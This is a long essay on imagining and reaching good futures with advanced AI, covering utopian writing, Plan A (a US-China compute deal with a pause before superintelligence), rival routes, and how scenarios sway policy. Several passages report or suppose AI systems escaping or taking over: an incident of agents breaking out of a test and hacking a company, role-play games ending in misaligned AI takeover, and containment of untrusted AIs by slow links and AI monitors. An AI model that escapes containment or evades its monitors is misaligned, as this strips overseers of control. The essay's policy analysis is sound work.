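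People can also use the promise of a magnificent future to justify harm in the present. Someone who simply multiplies probabilities by lives could accept a million deaths to raise the probability of a future with a trillion happy lives by one in a million. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* contrasts the suspicion of grand visions that formed after the catastrophes of the twentieth century with the outlook of Silicon Valley investors such as Marc Andreessen, who has written that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives." Karnofsky argues that people also use ends to justify means in debates about present-day policy, so this risk is no special reason to stop imagining the long-run future. He is right that the habit is common, but it is more dangerous when the imagined benefit is almost unlimited.

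Cave, academic director of a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, also draws on the turmoil of the twentieth century, but he wants to reform utopian thinking rather than abandon it. His "pragmatic utopianism" therefore pairs hope with humility. The two can conflict, since hope is a reason to act on a vision that humility is a reason to doubt. Icaria suggests one way to combine them. Anyone who proposes a utopia should say in advance what would happen if its residents disliked the rules, and which complaints would lead to a change.

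Others take similar positions. McManus (2026), in *Utopia and the socialist imagination*, praises utopian writers who offer "hope without guarantees", a middle way between blind optimism and resignation. In Existential Hope's *Can you build a great future by just being a good person?*, SJ Beard, a philosopher who studies existential risk, warns that aiming for a final "happy ever after" state could be dangerous. Like Kelly, Beard prefers steady improvement, and hopes each generation will raise children wiser than their parents.

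### What people would do all day

Even a society that doesn't force anything on its members might leave them with nothing to do. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* made AI risk widely known, wrote *Deep Utopia* (2024) about this problem. Index.vn describes its setting as an "already solved" world, in which AI has brought unprecedented prosperity and nobody has to work. Bostrom told The Independent that he hoped the book would make people more broad-minded about what they might want in the distant future.

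In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom distinguishes two levels of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, but people still have reasons to garden, train for marathons and bring up children. In deep redundancy, technology removes those reasons too. A pill makes people as fit as training would, and a robot may look after a child better than the parents do. Deep redundancy also affects leisure, because much of it consists of effort towards some result.

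Bostrom offers five things that could still make such a life good. The first two, pleasure and rich experience, require no effort. The third is activity that people enjoy for its own sake. The fourth is artificial purpose, which people create by adopting a goal with rules about how to reach it. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but isn't allowed to carry it there, so a machine that could carry it would be no help. The fifth is purpose that comes from other people and traditions. If a grandmother wants her grandson to sing at her birthday, a better singer can't replace him.

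Chess is some evidence that a life of invented goals need not feel hollow. Computers have outplayed the world champion since the 1990s, and people still devote years to the game. But chess players also have other things that depend on them, and nobody knows how much of the game's appeal would survive if nothing did. Purposes that come from other people seem more durable, because they depend on affection and promises, which can matter however capable the machines are.

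In his *Fun Theory* essays (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a utopia worth wanting needs challenge, novelty, real effort and real stakes. He suggests imagining a typical day for somebody who has lived in the utopia for a while, instead of the moment they hear the good news. "You will never have to work again" is wonderful news to an exhausted peasant, but it gives little idea of what he will be doing two months later.

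Yudkowsky applied this standard to the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Its people are rich, healthy and free, but vastly more intelligent machines called Minds run everything important, and he thought this robbed the human characters of their destiny. The criticism matters to AI companies because their leaders often cite these books. *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* quotes Hassabis saying that the world after AGI is "going to be like Iain Banks's Culture series." Karnofsky points out that most of the action in the books comes from the Culture's dealings with hostile civilisations. Readers may therefore enjoy the novels without learning whether they would enjoy ordinary life in the Culture.

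People could also try to prevent deep redundancy. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a proposal to build AI tutors and thinking aids instead of agents that decide and act alone. Its supporters think making one's own decisions is part of a good life, so they consider a world where people hand those decisions to AI worse, even if the AI decides well. But if an autonomous AI could find a cure in one year and scientists with AI tools needed three, patients would wait two more years so that other people could keep meaningful work.

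### A destination or a set of rules

Karnofsky tries to avoid the trade-off between vague and detailed utopias by describing a range of them. One end is today's world without cancer, which is better than the present but hardly inspiring. At the other end, everyone feels constant pleasure, which many people would consider a dystopia. In between is a world where everyone is healthy and comfortable, and most careers involve art, games or science. A more radical version adds much greater emotional calm, with less jealousy and less suffering over failure.

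Karnofsky then puts all four worlds behind doors. Each person starts in a waiting room, picks a door, and decides how to reconsider the choice later. They might keep a password that lets them leave at any time, or forget that leaving is possible and find themselves back in the waiting room after ten years. Anybody can design a new world and add a door. Karnofsky finds the waiting room more satisfying than any of the worlds it leads to.

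It still leaves hard questions. A couple may want different doors, and a child born behind one hasn't chosen it. The freedom to make a binding choice also conflicts with the freedom to change one's mind. Someone who chooses to forget the exit for ten years but is miserable after two can't leave, and people who remember the exit can't convince them it exists.

*Mapping Positive Visions* would call the four worlds destinations, because they specify what the future contains. The waiting room is a "generator", a set of conditions that lets people find good futures for themselves. The essay sorts current thinking about life after AGI into five overlapping groups that can be combined.

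| Vision | How it is meant to work | Chief gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation through abundance | Wealth makes conflict a bad gamble, and AI agents make bargaining cheap | Rivals may scramble for position before the abundance arrives |
| Liberal pluralism | Communities live by their own values, and anyone may leave | Somebody has to enforce the right to leave against very powerful opponents |
| Waypoints, such as viatopia | People postpone permanent choices while they learn more | Becoming safe enough to wait may itself require permanent choices |
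| Bargains with AIs | People accept a limited share of the universe in return for safety | People may have nothing to bargain with |
| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer | Nobody can easily check the AI's answer |

Abundance helps only with things that people can divide or produce more of. If two groups claim the same holy site, making both rich doesn't settle who gets it. The standard suggestion is a lottery, but believers who lost seem unlikely to accept the result.

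Pluralism depends on people being able to leave their communities. AI complicates this because someone could design digital minds that never want to leave, however badly their lives are going, and a right to leave would not help them. To prevent that, the authority that protects this right would also have to control what kinds of minds anyone may create, which is a great deal of power for an institution meant to let people live as they please.

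The bargaining vision depends on people knowing whether an AI will keep its promise, which they can't tell without reading its mind. If they could read it well enough to be sure, they could probably build an aligned AI instead and wouldn't need a bargain.

Preference extrapolation can be centralised or decentralised. In the centralised version, which Yudkowsky proposed, an AI looks for wishes that humanity would share on reflection, and is supposed to stop if it can't find any. In the decentralised version, each person has an AI representative that works out what they would want and bargains with other people's representatives. This gives no single system as much power, but it has no way to catch a mistake that everybody makes. In a society of slave owners, for example, the owners' representatives might negotiate a more efficient slave trade.

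People who disagree about these visions often disagree about facts. Those who fear that anyone with a powerful AI could cause a catastrophe will tolerate more concentrated power, while those who mainly fear a dictatorship want power spread out and will accept some disorder. The choice also depends on whether attack or defence becomes easier, because a world of many independent communities can't last if any one of them could easily destroy the others.

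Rules seem a better aim than a fixed end state, mainly because people can more easily correct a mistake about how to live if nobody has imposed one answer. But rules can become permanent too, and a ban on permanent arrangements works only if the ban itself lasts. *Mapping Positive Visions* suggests treating the ban like a constitution, which people can amend with broad agreement. This only partly solves the problem, since a constitution that is hard enough to amend is permanent in practice.

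Forethought suggests that governments could aim for viatopia by delaying decisions about who controls space and by making new institutions for global governance explicitly temporary. For instance, a treaty on mining asteroids might expire after 20 years so that people who know more can write a better one. But whoever gained most under the first treaty might be powerful enough to dictate the second.

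Viatopia also has the problem Karnofsky found with vague utopias. Few people can picture "many good futures remain reachable", let alone look forward to it. Writers can address this by proposing rules as the aim and describing in detail several lives those rules would allow. Describing a hermit, a large religious family and a professional gamer living under the same laws would teach readers more about pluralism than defining it would.

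### Building a whole world

Worldbuilding is a method from fiction in which the writer works out how a whole society functions before telling a story set in it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, held a worldbuilding contest in 2022. Its *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* explains that the institute thought media depictions of the future were overwhelmingly dystopian and wanted detailed routes to futures that people would want.

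Entrants had to set their worlds in 2045 and assume that AGI had existed for at least five years and that no major war or global catastrophe had happened. Each entry included a year-by-year timeline, short stories about daily life, answers to set questions about how the world worked, and a piece of art or other media.

Requiring several parts is useful because each can expose mistakes in the others. If a story shows a nurse working two days a week, the writer should explain in the timeline when hospitals automated the rest of her job, and in the answers who pays her. The fixed assumptions are also useful because they kept entrants from leaving AGI out, but they rule out the main dangers in advance. A coherent entry shows that its writer could imagine a good 2045 without contradiction, which is little evidence that a good 2045 is likely.

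The institute has since supported related work. A course in 2025 taught people to design scenarios for 2035, and *Tomorrow's AI*, a website from the same year, presents 13 futures, some good and some bad.

Most visions leave out institutions. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball argues that San Francisco has plenty of positive visions of technology, from flying cars to nuclear fusion, but lacks a positive vision of how society would run. He thinks many people in the industry quietly expect something like gradual disempowerment. He adapted the piece from a lecture at Harvard and presents it as his own view.

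Ball wants people to stay in charge, but his picture of that future is sketchy. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* criticizes him for offering little beyond people using AI to ask bolder questions, with no account of virtue. A pluralist could reply that people disagree about virtue and might reasonably want to settle it for themselves. The article's other criticism is harder to answer. If the government lets only a few trusted companies handle the most powerful AI, Ball needs to explain how everyone else would benefit.

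Karnofsky's world of art and games is a good example because he describes it in unusual detail. One artwork simulates the first 50 years of somebody's life. The person marries at about 25, divorces at about 50, and walks into a bar where a band is playing a song that fits the moment perfectly. People call the entire simulation a "song". The idea is memorable, and it uses technology to create a new experience instead of more of an old one.

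He also keeps disappointment in this world. Many people want to be famous creators, respected critics or champion players, and many of them fail. They get jealous and mock each other's taste. This makes the world less dull and gives readers reason to believe its people are still recognisably human.

The gaps in Karnofsky's utopia are mostly practical. Nobody can physically force anyone else to do anything, but he mentions no police or courts that would prevent it. Everyone has a minimum level of resources and can trade for more, but he gives no prices, so it is unclear whether an ordinary person could afford a 50-year song. He doesn't need to answer these questions to show that some appealing utopia is imaginable, though someone proposing this world as a goal for society would.

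### Rewriting a weak paragraph

Suppose the first draft of a vision reads: "By 2041, AI has ended scarcity. Diseases are a thing of the past, nobody has to work, and everyone flourishes." Here is a possible second draft:

> One Thursday in March 2041, Carol, a former payroll clerk in Hull, has a cracked tooth replaced. It has hurt since Sunday. The new one costs £30, a tenth of what she paid in 2026. She is 58 and has been out of work for six years. She lives on a public dividend of £2,100 a month, and a third of it still goes on rent. That evening she speaks for her rowing club before a panel of 40 residents chosen by lot. A shipbuilder wants the last stretch of river where the club can row, and is offering £15 a month to everyone in the district. Carol would rather keep the river, but her neighbour, whose household of six would get £90 a month, would rather have the money. The panel votes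 23 to 17 for the shipyard. The club moves eight miles upstream, and Carol, who has rowed since she was twelve, stops going. The panel will review its decision in five years.

The first change is to add a person, Carol, who lost her job to AI. Her life is therefore a harder test of the vision than an AI engineer's would be. The scene takes place on an ordinary day six years later, rather than on the day of the first dividend payment, when almost anyone would be happy. The details about her tooth and her age make the scene easier to imagine but no more likely to happen.

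The prices replace "ended scarcity", a claim nobody could check, and show that dental work has become much cheaper while land in Hull hasn't. Because Carol's tooth was aching, the reader also shares some of the relief that Orwell thought happiness depended on. The paragraph then moves on to the rest of her day, since being free of toothache won't keep her happy for long.

The conflict makes the future less dull and less uniform. Carol and her neighbour want different lives, and both are reasonable. More money can't give them both what they want, because the river has room for a shipyard or a rowing club but not both. A villain would have made the scene more exciting but less informative, since readers could assume everything would be fine without him.

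Carol has an income and good medical care, but she has still lost something she loved. Claiming that "everyone flourishes" assumes away losses like hers, which is one reason the claim is hard to believe. If readers know about Carol's loss and would still choose this future, their endorsement means more than that of readers who were told that nobody loses anything.

The panel is the institution in this draft. Without it, readers would have to assume that whoever runs Hull is wise and kind. Describing the panel also shows that a review after five years may come too late to bring the club back, because a shipyard is difficult to remove once built. A third draft could make the company set aside enough money to restore the river, but it would still need to explain how Britain came to pay Carol a dividend.

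## Showing how a good future could be reached

Paying Carol's dividend of £2,100 a month to each of Britain's roughly 55 million adults would cost about £1.4 trillion a year, nearly half of what the country produces today. Before 2041, either the British economy has to grow a great deal or somebody has to accept very heavy taxes, and Carol's story leaves out how either would happen.

Most positive visions describe life after advanced AI has arrived and skip the dangerous years before that, when people could lose control of it, go to war over it or let a small group keep it for themselves.

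### Working backwards

Backcasting is one way to show how a good future could be reached. The Canadian researcher John Robinson coined the term in 1982 while writing about energy policy. A planner chooses the end state, lists what must be true one step earlier, and repeats this until they reach the present. For each step, the planner then names who has to act, why they would want to, and how the step could fail.

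For Carol to be paid in 2041, Britain needs a source of revenue by about 2040. The leading AI companies are mostly American, so by the mid-2030s Britain must either own shares in them or have Washington's consent to tax them. Washington would want something in return, perhaps sites for data centres with plenty of electricity. To secure the future revenue, the British government would therefore have to approve new power stations in the late 2020s. This could fail because people near the sites would object immediately, while the dividend is more than ten years away.

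A chain like this shows what a vision depends on, but not how likely it is. Each step can look reasonable when traced back from the goal, even if nobody would take the first one. So planners should also work through the chain forwards, assuming everyone behaves as they probably would. The AI Futures Project calls this "scenario scrutiny". Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI fail this test.

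### Plan A in five steps

The project published its own plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its premise, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. The plan is a year-by-year story that deliberately departs from realism in one way, by having the American government make only good choices. Other countries still pursue their own interests.

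A safe superintelligence in 2040 requires a reliable method of alignment. The authors think that finding one will probably take years of work by AIs as good as the best human researchers, so those AIs must exist by the mid-2030s, and nobody may build anything much stronger until the method is found. Countries will hold back only if they can see their rivals doing the same, which requires a deal that allows inspections.

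In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. The United States and China agree in 2029 to ban the rapid self-improvement that would produce it. The American president has realised that no government can control AI while the race continues. China is losing the race, so an enforced tie suits it. Each country regulates its own companies and can check the other's activity.

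The next step is to find the chips. Only a few factories can make the best ones. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors in the factories ensure that new chips go only to declared data centres, which both governments monitor. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's estimate that sales records and the size of data centres would reveal 98.5% of the existing chips. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that the hardware would initially cost a few billion dollars and would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

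A government could still hide some chips. In the AI Futures Project's example, a secret Chinese project has the equivalent of 500,000 high-end chips, or one in 400 of the roughly 200 million in the world at that time. The AI Futures Project expects such an effort to take more than a decade to reach superintelligence, which is one reason it wants to finish by about 2040.

The third step is open research. Developers publish the methods and experiments from data centres that train AI, but not the finished models. Data centres that serve customers stay private, and slow connections between their chips make them very inefficient for training. Openness helps outsiders notice dangerous experiments and hidden loyalties. It also lets other companies and countries catch up, so none controls the best AI alone. From the early 2030s, both governments raise a shared limit on AI's abilities.

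By then the world has far more chips, a danger that Tom Davidson of Forethought calls "dry tinder". Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times faster, so a hundred times as much makes it about ten times faster. A last stretch to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2029 might take only five weeks if the deal collapsed later. The plan therefore makes new data centres easy to destroy. Both governments hold kill switches, or America builds its data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the other side could quickly seize them.

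In the mid-2030s, AI matches the best human experts, and the limit on its capabilities stops rising. Because the plan doesn't assume that these AIs are trustworthy, they run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies watch them. Huge numbers of copies work on alignment while others do most of the world's paid work. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on the citizen's dividend.

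Once governments are convinced that AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear launches, while people continue to make ordinary policy. The last step comes in 2040, when the AIs build superintelligence. If nobody has solved alignment by then, the pause continues.

| Step | Who has to act | Why they might | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal, 2029 | American and Chinese leaders | Washington fears losing control; Beijing fears losing the race | AI research automates itself before they agree |
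| Declared data centres | Chipmakers and data-centre owners | They can't buy or sell new chips otherwise | A government hides more chips than expected |
| Open research | AI companies | The law requires it, and they can read their rivals' work | They publish too little for anyone to follow |
| Pause, mid-2030s | Both governments | AI is already making them rich, and alignment needs time | A new government lifts the limits |
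| Superintelligence, 2040 | Governments and the AIs they trust | The deal may not last much longer | The alignment method has a flaw that nobody found |

### The alternatives it rejects

In the story, the American president has four other options. Plan D, the default, is to race as fast as possible. Plan C is to slow down by a few months, the most America can do without losing its lead of about six months over China. Plan B adds efforts to hold China back, from strict export controls to sabotage or even military strikes. Plan S is to shut AI development down.

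Kokotajlo rejects the first three mainly because they don't allow enough time. He thinks aligning superintelligence will probably take more than a year, and that even a decade might not be enough for human researchers alone.

Kokotajlo finds it harder to choose between Plan A and a shutdown (Plan S). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose something close to Plan S in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. People would keep the safe AI they already had. Kokotajlo's main worry is that such a deal would eventually break down. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades but expired in 2026. Kokotajlo says he might switch to Plan S if he were convinced that an agreement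 could stay stable for decades.

A reader suggested also destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them. Rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to make another agreement if the first collapsed. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but it worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be much more dangerous in a world with few other chips. So even the AI Futures Project doesn't claim that its plan clearly beats a well-enforced shutdown.

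### The authors' odds

The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Their latest figure in August 2026 was 18%, up from 15%, according to Lawfare's interviewer. Their figure for Plan D had fallen from 30% to 20%. The change followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company.

Kokotajlo also sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan goes ahead, and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Combined with the 5–20% chance of adoption, this gives only about a 4–17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Even then, the future could turn out badly in other ways.

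A plan that leaves a 15% risk of catastrophe is attractive only if the alternatives are worse. Kokotajlo thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. If that means a 55% risk of catastrophe, the plan cuts it by 40 percentage points. But for someone who puts the current risk at 5%, the plan can cut it by five points at most, and if they think a failed deal might start a war, that danger could easily outweigh the gain.

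The project has also tried the plan in about ten role-playing games. These went much better on average than its usual games, but some ended in disaster. In roughly two, the players restricted computing power without opening up research, so they made little progress on alignment. A new American government then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. In another game, the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. The good results are weak evidence for the plan because every game began with America and China wanting a deal, and getting them to want one may be the hardest part.

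### Objections and replies

Many critics think the politics are unrealistic. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that inspections can't settle which country ends up stronger. China would like the deal because it gets access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but the US would reject it for the same reasons. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead, China would see it as containment.

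Kokotajlo replies that America would keep its lead in computing power throughout. This only partly answers Friedman, since the plan is for other countries' AI to catch up in capability. Kokotajlo also says people in Washington know what is politically possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible after AI has changed the world. That is fair, although a frightening crisis could make governments race harder instead.

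Outside forecasts suggest that even a treaty weaker than Plan A is unlikely soon. In an older snapshot of Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), forecasters gave a 17% chance by 2030 and 36% by 2040. The question covers any treaty that controls or monitors AI development, so a deal as demanding as Plan A must be less likely. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* cites a modest precedent, a 2024 agreement that only a human could launch a nuclear strike. Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) reports another, that the two countries said in 2026 they would resume talks on AI safety. But promising to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons is a much smaller concession than opening a country's best laboratories to a rival.

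Another reader pointed out that a deal could be good for China but bad for Xi and his circle, who might lose power as ordinary citizens became rich. One reply was that losing the race to America would endanger those leaders even more.

The deal in the story may also come too late. It starts in 2029, but Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research is the end of 2028, which implies about an even chance that the research is automated before the deal starts. He now wishes the story had America regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This would start the slowdown sooner and make the American offer more believable.

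A more technical objection is that better algorithms could make the limits on chips useless. Suppose training a dangerous AI takes a million chips in 2030. If algorithms become 30% more efficient each year, it would still take about 73,000 chips in 2040, which would be hard to hide. If they become three times as efficient each year, 17 chips would be enough, and no inspector could find them all.

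The AI Futures Project's plan proposes that researchers share new ideas, but one reader wants to stop them from doing so. The Project answers that companies would invest less in new algorithms if they had to publish them, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader quotes Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, as conceding that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulation. A critic doubts that regulators could do this. He imagines an American agency of 200 people that receives a vague warning about an Indian model while it is handling complaints about bias and harm to fish. By the time it acts, other companies have copied the technique. He thinks regulators could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most, and is much more confident that they could control chips and factories.

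A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objects that the plan doesn't account for nationalisation. AI companies are unpopular, and a candidate who promised to take them over would have a simpler message than one who promised a complicated treaty. The reader argues that the Defense Production Act, which lets the American government direct private industry, already provides the authority. Kokotajlo worries about one man controlling all the AIs after a nationalisation, so he wants leading AI companies in several countries. But a president could take over the American companies before the others had caught up, and the plan doesn't adequately address that.

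Plan A would also delay useful inventions, and a reader of Astral Codex Ten notes that it would do so for no reason if AI stops improving itself. Scott Alexander replies that slow progress under the plan would still be faster than most enthusiasts expect, with cures for cancer by 2035. His reply answers people who expect explosive growth, but not those who expect AI to be a normal technology. If the latter group is right, patients would wait longer for treatments that were never dangerous to develop. The plan could reduce this delay by tying its limits to measured abilities instead of dates, so that they would apply only if AI started to automate its own research.

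### Controllable tools and decentralised defence

Plan A assumes that people will eventually build superintelligence and is meant to make it safe. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, describes two other routes in *AI Pathways*, whose scenarios run to 2035. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents them as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements. Metaculus hosts forecasting questions on the scenarios' milestones, so outsiders can check whether either route is becoming more likely.

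In the Tool AI pathway, people build powerful systems that remain under human oversight and democratic control. A tool might propose a thousand drug molecules, for example, while scientists choose which ones to test. These tools are slower than autonomous AI, as are the thinking aids meant to keep human work meaningful, so companies would be tempted to let the AI work alone. Governments would have to forbid autonomous systems, make their owners pay for the risk, or persuade customers to prefer tools. If other countries didn't follow, the pressure to give the tools more autonomy would return.

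The other pathway is d/acc, short for decentralised or defensive acceleration. The idea is associated with Vitalik Buterin, a contributor to the project and co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Its supporters want many people and groups to develop AI and to speed up protective technologies, which might include software that repairs its own security holes or sensors that detect a new virus in the air. This route needs the least agreement between rivals, because a country with good defences is safer whatever its neighbours do.

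Relying on defence works only where defence can keep up with attack. Kokotajlo thinks well-funded defenders with better AI can mostly handle criminals and terrorists, but he makes an exception for biological weapons, because one person with a dangerous enough pathogen might do enormous harm. Defences against hackers and viruses also don't stop a company from building a superintelligence that it can't control.

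In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Beatrice Erkers, who runs the programme behind the scenarios, discusses how the two could be combined. For instance, a country could restrict autonomous systems while paying for better defences, and a later treaty would have less to prevent.

America could also try to stay ahead without a deal. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the country strengthen controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, have its intelligence agencies monitor foreign computing power, and invest in resilience. IFP hopes these steps would give America more time and bargaining power before AI automates AI research.

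| Route | Governments | Companies | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Make a deal and inspect each other for a decade | Publish research and stay under a shared ceiling | Accept inspections and keep to the ceiling |
| Shutdown | Restrict large training runs and dangerous research | Keep existing products but stop building stronger AI | Join the ban and don't cheat |
| Longer American lead | Tighten chip controls and watch foreign data centres | Stop others from copying their models | Fail to get around the controls |
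| Tool AI | Limit autonomous systems | Give up some speed and profit | Show similar restraint, or gain little by refusing |
| Decentralised defence | Pay for defences and share them widely | Build protective technology | No agreement needed while defence keeps up with attack |

A country can start improving its defences now without its rival's agreement, but that wouldn't stop the rival from continuing towards superintelligence. Plan A and a shutdown would restrain the rival directly, but they need its consent. It seems sensible to start with defences and domestic rules while preparing for a deal, since most of that work would be useful even without one.

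### Testing a route

The best way to test a plan for reaching a good future is to have someone try to make it fail. Kokotajlo gives the example of the Japanese navy before the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one of its war games, the officer playing the Americans had ships waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because they thought the Americans didn't know they were coming, but the Americans did know and won the battle. Anyone who proposes a treaty on AI should ask a capable opponent to play China, an AI company or a misaligned AI, and change the plan if that opponent wins.

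A credible route also has to account for elections. Between the deal in 2029 and superintelligence in 2040, Americans would elect a president in 2032 and 2036, and either winner could withdraw. If each had a 20% chance of doing so, the deal would have only a 64% chance (0.8²) of lasting, before counting anything China might do. Planners can improve those odds by giving voters a benefit that ends with the deal, such as a dividend.

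What happens if the route fails halfway matters just as much. A collapsed Plan A could be worse than no plan if it left behind a hundred times as many chips. The kill switches are meant to prevent this. A Tool AI route would need a similar safeguard, because a company could remove the restrictions from a powerful tool much faster than it could build a new system.

Finally, a route needs a first step that somebody can take now. Kokotajlo suggests tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to use, for example, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. He also wants engineers to build the monitoring devices before any summit. These would take one or two years to develop, so work has to begin by 2028 for a deal in 2029. If nobody has tested a working device in a real data centre by the end of 2028, the rest of the timetable will be hard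 to believe.

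## How vivid visions affect policy

Plan A can't happen unless leaders in Washington and Beijing want it. The AI Futures Project wrote it as a story partly because people find stories easier to read than policy papers. Stories about the future have reached presidents before, but it is much harder to show that they changed what those presidents did.

A vision can affect attention, beliefs and decisions, and each effect requires different evidence. Sales and viewing figures measure attention, but people who want a story to have mattered often cite them as evidence that it changed decisions. To find out whether a vision changed beliefs, researchers have to question people before and after they see it, or compare them with people who never saw it. To show that it changed a decision, researchers need a record that the decision-maker saw the vision first and acted because of it, and some reason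 to think the decision-maker wouldn't have acted anyway.

### Four cases from before AI

Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) started a political movement. Its hero falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes in 2000, when the nation owns all industry and pays everybody the same income. By 1891 readers had set up about 160 "Nationalist" clubs to bring this about. Members in Massachusetts campaigned for a law letting towns run their own gas and electricity works, and the state passed one that year. Many members then joined the People's Party, whose 1892 platform demanded public ownership of railways, telegraphs and telephones.

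The clubs are good evidence that the novel changed what people did, since they wouldn't have existed without it. The party platform is weaker evidence, because farmers angry about freight charges already had their own reasons to demand public railways. Most of the clubs had disappeared by the mid-1890s, and the United States did not nationalise its industry.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues, used a computer model to argue that if trends continued, growth would end within a century, probably in a sudden fall in population and industrial output. It sold millions of copies. An early version so impressed Sicco Mansholt, a vice-president of the European Commission, that he urged the Commission to plan for a Europe that consumed less. He became its president a few weeks later, but the Commission never adopted his programme.

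Readers also treated calculations in *The Limits to Growth* as predictions. *The Limits to Growth* calculated that known gold reserves would last nine years if consumption kept growing at the same rate, or 29 years if there were five times as much gold. Critics later cited the nine years as a failed forecast.

The film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, has the best-documented effect on a decision. In *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that Ronald Reagan watched it in June 1983 and asked his top general whether that could really happen. A week later, the general told him the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

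The president's question came from *WarGames*, and it led his officials to begin a review. But the film was not the only cause. Real teenage hackers were in the news that summer, and the screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had been warning about the problem since 1967. The film probably brought an existing expert warning to the president, who could act on it. It didn't determine the content of the policy, which gave the National Security Agency so much power over civilian computers that Congress took much of it away in 1987.

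About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, when it aired in November 1983. Reagan had seen it in October and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed." The diary is strong evidence that the film affected his mood, but poor evidence for the common claim that it led to the 1987 treaty in which he and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. In the same entry, Reagan concluded that America had to keep its deterrent as well as prevent a war, and new American missiles began arriving in West Germany within days of the broadcast. The treaty came four years later, after a change of leader in Moscow.

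### *AI 2027* and the White House

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in the first few weeks. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland puts the reaction to the scenario at roughly the 90th percentile of what its authors had expected. He thinks people who came to AI safety through the story have a clearer picture of the danger than they might have had otherwise. He was disappointed that so few of them wrote good scenarios of their own.

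Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The blogger SE Gyges quotes the exchange in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* and concludes that the story completely failed to make Vance take a pause seriously. A commenter replies that Washington has seen every emerging technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, so it is remarkable that Vance didn't reject the idea at once. Both are guessing what Vance would have said if he had never read the story. The interview shows that the story got his attention, but he announced no decision.

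In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo acknowledged that AI was progressing somewhat more slowly than in the story *AI 2027*. Marcus reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled. Marcus, a longtime critic of claims that AGI is near, argues that America had built its whole AI policy around the story's premise. Krishnan's complaint suggests that people in the White House had taken the story seriously. But the administration had already turned from safety towards growth in January 2025, about ten weeks before *AI 2027* came out, so the story can't have caused that turn and at most gave officials another reason to continue.

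British officials use scenarios more routinely. GO-Science reports that departments across government have used its 2023 set to stress-test policies, and that there is regular demand for it. This is better evidence than a vice president's passing remark, because testing a policy is part of making one, but it doesn't show that any policy changed. A department could easily check by recording its preferred option before and after the workshop, with the reasons for any difference.

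### The Citrini scenario and the stock market

On Sunday 22 February 2026, a small firm called Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a 7,000-word memo written as if in June 2028. In it, AI agents replace huge numbers of office workers, who then stop spending. Unemployment passes 10% and share prices collapse. The preface, reprinted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction." Millions of people saw it online, and on Monday the shares of many companies it named fell sharply. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the fall may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

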